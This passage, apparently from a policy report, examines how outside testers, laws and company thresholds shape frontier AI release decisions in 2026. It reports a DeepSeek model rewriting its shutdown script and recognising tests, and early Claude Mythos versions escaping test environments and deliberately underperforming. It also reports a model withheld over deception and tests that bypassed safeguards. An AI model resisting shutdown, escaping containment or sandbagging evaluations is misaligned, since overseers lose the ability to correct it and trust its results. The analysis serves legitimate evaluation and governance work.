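Testers also keep questions private so that later models cannot learn the answers in training. SecureBio withholds some questions from everyone, including developers, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them. SecureBio also puts unique strings of text in its test files so that it can search for leaks. It gives developers only overall scores so that they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. But secrecy makes it hard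 to judge how difficult a test is. Anthropic's Claude 4 card reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but included no example, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. One sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out, would have made this clear with little downside.

All three reasons are legitimate, but they can also be used to hide an embarrassing result. Readers can't tell which is happening, so someone independent has to look at the full evidence.

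### Time, versions and filters

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, testing the same thing by an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. How well outside testers can do any of these depends on how much time they get and what they are allowed to test.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week, which was far too short for a trial with people. It was also unsure how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user, because it had not tested this systematically.

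Testers also need to know which filters are on. A test with the filters off better shows what the model can do, while one with them on shows what an ordinary user would get. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one users will get and another without filters or safety training. It tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the trained refusals still on. On a set of 542 prompts that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous ones than GPT-5.4 had. SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion from this because it had tested GPT-5.4 with the filters on.

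Developers often keep working on a model after outside testers have finished. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, and Anthropic published them in the system card on 9 November. Later training can change a model considerably, as it changed GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits, so a developer should say what changed after the outside test. Otherwise readers may assume that the result applies to the released model.

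Outside testers with little time also rely heavily on the developer's data. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could look for inconsistencies in this material but had no time to reproduce most of it.

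### METR's review of the August risk report

METR had more time and access when it reviewed one part of Anthropic's August report, and could compare the public text with a private version and with internal data. The part it reviewed is about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research rather than about weapons.

Anthropic's warning threshold for this risk is based on a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

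The figure of 1.97 is below two, but readers of the public version could not have known how close it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

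METR did this work as part of a larger study of Anthropic's pace of progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to use the unreleased models.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR conceded that readers had to rely on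 its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

This arrangement is much better than silent editing, because readers know that something is missing and that an outsider has seen it. But they still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR also published its review sixteen weeks after the date the August report describes, which was too late to influence any decision about the July models.

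### Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model

Chinese developers have also begun to use outside testers. In November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). The same month, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned.

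Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI found the August version of the model less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored higher than human experts on some sets of biology questions.

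The safeguards were weaker. When Concordia AI tried to get around them, adjusting its attacks as it went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails around the model recovered 18 to 47 points. People who download the weights can leave these guardrails out, so the results without them are more relevant here.

Even those results are probably too favourable. Concordia AI used the model only through its programming interface, so it did not do the adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The assessment also came out more than three months after the August version, by which time DeepSeek could no longer take back the weights.

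Concordia AI checked its logs for signs that the model recognised the tests, and found them often on some well-known tests. One of these measured whether the model resists being shut down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, but Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of recognising the test. Many developers' system cards would be more useful if they included a check like this.

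### Who pays, and who can stop publication

An outside tester who depends on the developer for money, access or permission to publish may hesitate to criticise it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard for independent assessments, AEF-1, which covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the handling of sensitive information.

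SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies the standard in its own work. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, but never accepts payment that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

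DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. METR took no payment for its work on Anthropic, though for the larger study it accepted free use of the company's models. The terms of publication vary more, even between reviews of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block its publication altogether.

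| Outside work | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on the August risk report | Block publication or remove any part |
| METR on Anthropic's pace of progress | Remove any non-public information, with METR free to disclose this |
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nothing |

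Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. But a developer's right to block publication matters even when the developer doesn't use it, because the public can read only the reviews that the developer allows and can't know how many it has blocked.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for outside testers, has large gaps. Its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. Testers must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Testers' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop a tester from worrying that it will lose access to the next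 model if its report is harsh.

Stricter rules could close most of these gaps. Testers' fear of losing access is harder to address, because it will last as long as developers choose their testers. It also affects Concordia AI, which had full control over its report but may want DeepSeek's business again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund testers. This would help with hosted models, which outsiders can't test before release without the developer's consent. It is less necessary for open-weight models, since anyone can test them after release, as Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3.

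Company leaders, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have called for outside testers to work inside AI companies. More than 100 people responded in September 2026 by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want several testing organisations at each company, which would reduce the company's influence over any one of them. They want each organisation to control what it writes, to have no other significant business with the company, and to be free to publish its disagreements with the other testers and with the company's staff.

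### What government institutes add

Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers, and they can use secret information. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, under voluntary agreements, and published the results. They often start testing open-weight models later. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, after the weights were public.

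The results of some government tests stay secret. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (2025) says that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the agency gives the company only general measures and guidance. This secrecy is sensible for nuclear information, but it means the public can check only that the tests took place.

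Institutes in different countries have also worked to make their results comparable. AISI reports that an international network of institutes has completed its first guidance on good practice, which is also meant for private testers. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises testers to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in what circumstances its results apply. STREAM recommends reporting much of the same information.

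### What developers must disclose by law

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new leading model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the European Commission can enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
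| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also state how much outsiders took part in the assessments, but they don't have to involve any. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state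 can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

A developer could meet these requirements with a system card that would score badly under STREAM, because the law requires summaries rather than the details needed to check them. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful, because a developer that published a reassuring summary despite internal evidence of danger would risk a penalty.

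The EU code goes further on outside testing by requiring companies that sign it to use qualified independent testers, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The effect of this requirement depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office held a workshop on that question. Concordia AI was one of 20 organisations selected to take part.

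Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. Unlike a model tester, an auditor of internal controls may never use the model, though it can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised and might have noticed that Anthropic's filters were off.

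Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. The question is still fair, because a company that can choose and pay its own auditor can avoid the strict ones.

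## Rules that turn test results into a release decision

Once a developer has test results and a risk report for a model, it still has to decide whether to release it. It can decide case by case, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or follow a rule it wrote before seeing the results. Such a rule may set a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be, compare the new model with models people can already use, or weigh the expected harm of a release against its benefits. Most written policies combine these approaches.

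### Fixed thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards before release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and Anthropic had added the required safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Under a rule like this, the developer does not have to estimate how many people a release might harm, and outsiders can check its decisions against a stated commitment.

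The three best-known frameworks set these thresholds:

| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
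| Cyberattacks | No threshold of this kind | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The biological thresholds are similar, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have another one for help in creating new kinds of weapon. The cyber thresholds differ much more. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, although it had no cyber threshold that required this, so one of the most important release decisions of 2026 fell outside the company's formal rule.

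Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" also leave a lot open to interpretation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that copied the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall. The scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

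Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, one of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. Revision is reasonable when the evidence changes this fast, but changes every few weeks make it harder to hold a company to its promises.

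According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February version turned some of Anthropic's earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will try to advance but does not commit to following alone. One recommendation is that developers whose models reach certain thresholds should give a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors do, to keep filters, access controls and security measures in place for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry.

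All these rules suit hosted models best, because a host controls most of the safeguards they require. If an open-weight model crosses the threshold, its developer has to remove the ability, show that the risk is acceptable without those safeguards, or keep the weights private.

### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a model that needed the stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies. None of the three frameworks gives a veto to anyone outside the company's governance.

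These three are clearer than most. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave unclear who has the final say or can veto a release, and use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company that violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise only to consider a pause is hard to break.

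### Comparison with models already available

A developer can ask whether a model is more dangerous than another model, instead of how dangerous it is on its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two comparisons that can justify a release. In the first, the new model is less capable overall than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards. In the second, it is about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, and the developer will apply similar safeguards to it. If neither is true, the developer tests whether the model removes a specific obstacle to an attack, and then simulates large parts of an attack, for example in laboratory trials with novices.

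Comparison takes little work because a developer can often do it with benchmarks alone, and it avoids the hard problem of estimating deaths from a score. For open weights, it also fits the idea of marginal risk.

But the comparison can't show that a new model is safe unless the reference model is safe. The Forum's version uses a reference model that someone has judged safe. A developer deciding whether to publish weights often uses the strongest model already available for download, which nobody may have judged safe. One careless release then makes it easier for every other developer to justify releasing its own model.

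The strongest reference model's score may also be too high by chance. When testers measure ten similar models with some error, the highest score probably overstates that model's ability, which makes the new model look weaker by comparison. Even models with equal scores can pose different risks, because one that runs on a desktop computer gives more people access to a dangerous ability than one that needs a data centre.

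### DeepSeek's policy for open weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that applies this kind of comparison to open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company approves hosted service and open weights separately, so a model approved for its website is not automatically approved for download. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) explains that DeepSeek has less control over how people use downloaded weights, which is also why it tests them without its servers' filters.

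智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses three things in each of its policy's four risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control. It considers what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned form of release make the risk acceptable. For open weights, the model's tendencies should count for little, because other people can change them with fine-tuning.

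DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only as a hosted service.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
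| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, with a written internal record, and approval by the ethics committee |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not determine its level, because a model that is mediocre on average can still lead in one dangerous area. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area tested, so it would probably count as L1 in each, even though its safeguards were weak. A new model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, would be at least L2 in that area.

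A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says it will not cross, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. The red lines follow a framework written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports five red lines across the four areas, each defined by where the model runs, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritises safeguards that still work after the weights are released, which would favour filtering the training data over filtering the model's answers.

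An artificial intelligence ethics committee of at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, oversees DeepSeek's risk management policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate a model's safety from those who manage its release, which should protect the test results from commercial pressure. But the committee that acts on those results includes managers and product staff, and no outsider is guaranteed a vote. It is unclear how far management can overrule the committee.

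If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Switching versions helps only if the replacement goes through the same tests.

The safety margin is the hardest part for outsiders to check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. DeepSeek must state in each model card that it completed the assessment, and must summarise the results and give its reasons for the release, but readers may still be unable to tell from that summary whether the margin is wide or very thin.

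By 4 December the document was gone from DeepSeek's website. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews described the policy as current and did not mention the removal. It is unclear whether the document has returned, or whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy, is revising it or took the file down for another reason. Until DeepSeek explains the removal, the policy is better evidence of the company's past thinking than of its future actions.

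### How small increases add up

Suppose every developer may publish a model that raises the risk by up to 10% compared with the strongest model already available. Each release becomes the reference for the next, so after *n* releases the total risk is

starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

A level that rises 10% with each release reaches 1.61 times its starting value after five releases (1.1⁵) and more than doubles after eight. Those releases could happen quickly. Between June and November 2026, Chinese developers released or announced GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 as open-weight models, though the developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 say they limited those models' hacking ability.

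DeepSeek's levels have the same problem. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model, but an L2 model can raise the highest ability available for download. Once DeepSeek publishes one, a slightly weaker model that would previously have needed the committee's approval becomes L1. The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves as leading hosted models improve. A model that was L3 in spring may be L2 by autumn without having become any safer, so for that model the boundary acts partly as a delay.

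For each identified harm, 智东西 reports, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution is better than ignoring it, but no reported part of DeepSeek's policy sets a total at which releases must stop. The total also depends on other developers' models, which DeepSeek doesn't control.

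The red lines could solve more of the problem if they stay fixed and DeepSeek compares them with the total risk rather than the risk added by one release. But L1 models need no red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could release many more of them after the total risk had passed a red line. Those releases would not raise the highest ability available, but they could make it cheaper to use or spread it more widely.

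Another remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, which do not improve as companies release new models. Limiting the increase from each release instead would be very hard to enforce. To keep the total increase over five releases to 10%, each could add only 1.9%, because 1.1^(1/5) ≈ 1.019. No test described so far can reliably detect a difference that small. Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 people could not rule out a gain of five percentage points. The 61% rise produced by five increases of 10% is easier to detect, but only if someone measures it from the original starting point.

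A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can lead a developer to withhold a model when an equally capable one is already public. Withholding it then protects almost nobody, and the developer loses users to the one that released. It makes sense to use the marginal figure to judge how much one developer can achieve by holding back. The cumulative figure is still needed to judge whether the danger has grown enough to require a response that no single developer can provide, such as stricter checks on DNA orders or common rules for all developers.

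### Weighing expected deaths against benefits

Developers can use a threshold to decide when to worry, but not to judge whether the benefits of a release would outweigh its harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, weighs the two for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published them and hosted ones had good safeguards.

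Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

so reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of pandemics much worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt does expect the worst cases to account for much of the harm, and calls the estimate very uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights bring ordinary economic benefits that large, compared with offering the same models only as a hosted service.

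The case for release depends instead on reducing a larger danger, that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and thinks AI may kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation. Open weights let outside researchers retrain models and study their internal workings, which could make later systems safer, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from release, but does not campaign for open weights because the benefits are so uncertain.

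A very small benefit would be enough to change the conclusion. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release lowered that number by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, offsetting the deaths it is estimated to cause. If it raised the number by the same fraction, for instance by helping more people build powerful AI faster, it would double the estimated deaths from open release. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be confident of its direction. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on Greenblatt's general view of how open weights affect AI safety, and someone with a different view could accept every figure about pandemics and still reach the opposite answer.

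One reader objected in the comments that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is right, developers could keep their largest models hosted without hindering research much. Greenblatt expected researchers to use large models more as the tools improved, but agreed that the benefit to research was uncertain. That benefit would also shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to hosted models.

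Even so, weighing costs and benefits brings in options that a yes-or-no threshold leaves out. Greenblatt thinks that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Either measure could do more good than a long argument over whether to publish an unfiltered model.

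The method also shows when an answer should change. Greenblatt would probably oppose open release once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. METR's figure of 1.97 for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the best hosted models may already have passed the 1.5 threshold.

The main practical weakness is that the developer, which gains from a release, would weigh the benefits and harms, while most of the people who might die have no say. Greenblatt calls publishing a model that may be this dangerous "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative citizens' assembly, makes the decision.

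### When waiting is better than releasing

A release can have more expected benefit than harm and still be a mistake if the developer could learn more first. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit if the model is harmless and cause 50 units of net harm if it is dangerous, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%. A six-month study would show which it is, but the delay would lose a fifth of the benefit. A developer that hosted the model instead of publishing its weights could release it now and switch it off if the study showed it was dangerous, by which time it might have done 5 units of harm.

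| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4.0 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Host the model now, switch it off if dangerous | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Waiting is better than publishing the weights now because it keeps open the choice not to publish, even though publishing now has a positive value in a simple weighing of costs and benefits. The same uncertainty is a much weaker reason to delay a hosted model, since the developer can still withdraw it after release. The numbers also support hosting a model first and publishing the weights later, as long as hosted access provides most of the benefit.

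Waiting helps only if the evidence is likely to arrive. If the study tells the developer nothing, it will have lost a fifth of the benefit and will face the same gamble, now worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2. If *q* is the chance that the study gives a clear answer, waiting is worth

2.2 + 5*q*

which exceeds 4 only when *q* is above 36%. A developer that has planned a suitable trial can make a good case for waiting. One that simply hopes to understand the model better in six months has a weak case.

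Delaying release also holds back security teams and outside safety researchers who need the weights. Some security teams need to run a model on their own machines and modify it, and DeepSeek's policy counts this use as a benefit of open release. In the example, if a six-month wait loses more than about 56% of the benefit, publishing at once is better even if the study is certain to give an answer. Giving vetted defenders and researchers early access avoids part of this loss, but a developer that gives out copies of the weights has to trust the recipients not to leak them.

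If another company publishes an equally capable model two months into a delay, continuing to wait prevents much less harm. It may still be worthwhile if the delayed model is cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the published one. A delay should therefore have an end date and a list of the evidence the developer is waiting for. Without these, opponents of the release can keep asking for more studies, and a developer can announce a delay to look careful and learn nothing from it.

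### What an inconclusive test should mean

Many test results will be inconclusive. In the earlier example, the laboratory trial with 50 people per group was consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than 20 points. A developer that reads such a result as "no evidence of danger" and publishes the weights is treating the remaining chance of danger as zero. Given the benefits and harms in the table, publishing has a negative expected value if that chance is above one in six, and a small trial can easily leave it higher.

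Counting an inconclusive test as a pass also rewards bad testing, because a developer is less likely to find a dangerous capability if it recruits fewer people or puts less effort into drawing out the model's full abilities. If the developer has to prove that the risk is low, it has a reason to run a larger and better test.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for models that can. This was sensible for a hosted model, because Anthropic could relax the safeguards later if better tests showed they were unnecessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't apply most of those safeguards, so the equivalent precaution is to hold back the weights while it runs a stronger test.

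DeepSeek's L3 rule also puts the burden of proof on the company, which may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin. The lower levels are less strict if DeepSeek sorts models by score alone. In Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the gap was smaller than the margin of error. If Mythos Preview were the only leading hosted model, the scores would put GLM-5.3 just below it, at L2, though it may be as good. A careful rule would assign a model to the highest level that is plausible given its results, and let the developer argue for a lower one with more data.

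A rule that required proof of safety would block every release, because no test can rule out danger completely. The developer should state in advance how large a chance of the model crossing the danger threshold it will accept, and which further test it will run if the first can't show that the chance is below that limit. It should also say what it will do if time runs out before the tests settle the question. For example, it could offer a hosted model to a limited group, with full safeguards and monitoring, and keep the weights private.

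## Four release decisions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview, letting a limited group use it while keeping the weights private. By the end of September three other developers had also made difficult release decisions, and each chose differently.

| Model | What the developer had to worry about | Decision | Can the developer still change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
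| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Access for selected defenders, then a public model of the same class in June | Yes |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July) | Misuse once someone removes the safeguards | Open weights | No |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August) | Fast growth in hacking ability | Open weights after a two-week delay | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Deception, and acting beyond its instructions | No release | Yes |

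### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. In June the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

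A software owner can often fix a known flaw without an exploit, but an attacker can't do much without one. If Epoch AI is right, the model's clearest advance was in developing exploits, which is a good reason to restrict it. If so, defenders might also have been able to use older models, with the same effort, to find some of the flaws they later found with this one.

Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April, the day it announced the model, and gave more than 40 partners access to the model, according to the news site NCT. The site also reports that early versions of the model had escaped from secured test environments and deliberately scored low on evaluations.

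The early-access programme, Project Glasswing, gave the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares this to responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and letting it issue a patch before telling the public.

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public 63 days later, on 9 June. This model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Rerouting a request is less disruptive than refusing it, because a programmer whose harmless question triggers the safeguard still gets an answer. But a defender with a legitimate need for the stronger model also gets the weaker one.

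Defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This was a lot of useful work, but the total does not measure how many attacks it prevented. A vulnerability stays dangerous until the software's owner has written a patch and users have installed it, and attackers would never have found some of these flaws. A better measure would be how often attackers later tried to use flaws that the partners had repaired. A hospital or volunteer software project outside the programme benefited only if a partner happened to examine software it used.

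### Inkling

Thinking Machines, a US AI company, released the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in July. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

Its own tests fell into three groups. The first tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, which can show whether a model refuses too much or too little. Results in all three groups were similar to those of other open-weight models.

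Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for how its models should behave |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, for example through advice on self-harm or eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

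Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models made possible. Where they compared safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The company's post gives no scores, so readers have to trust its summary. Still, Inkling had a broader set of outside tests before release than most open-weight models have had.

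The company then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. The altered versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This was the right kind of test for open weights, but it was weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which included further training in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only training to comply, so a skilled attacker might make Inkling more capable of harm than the company did.

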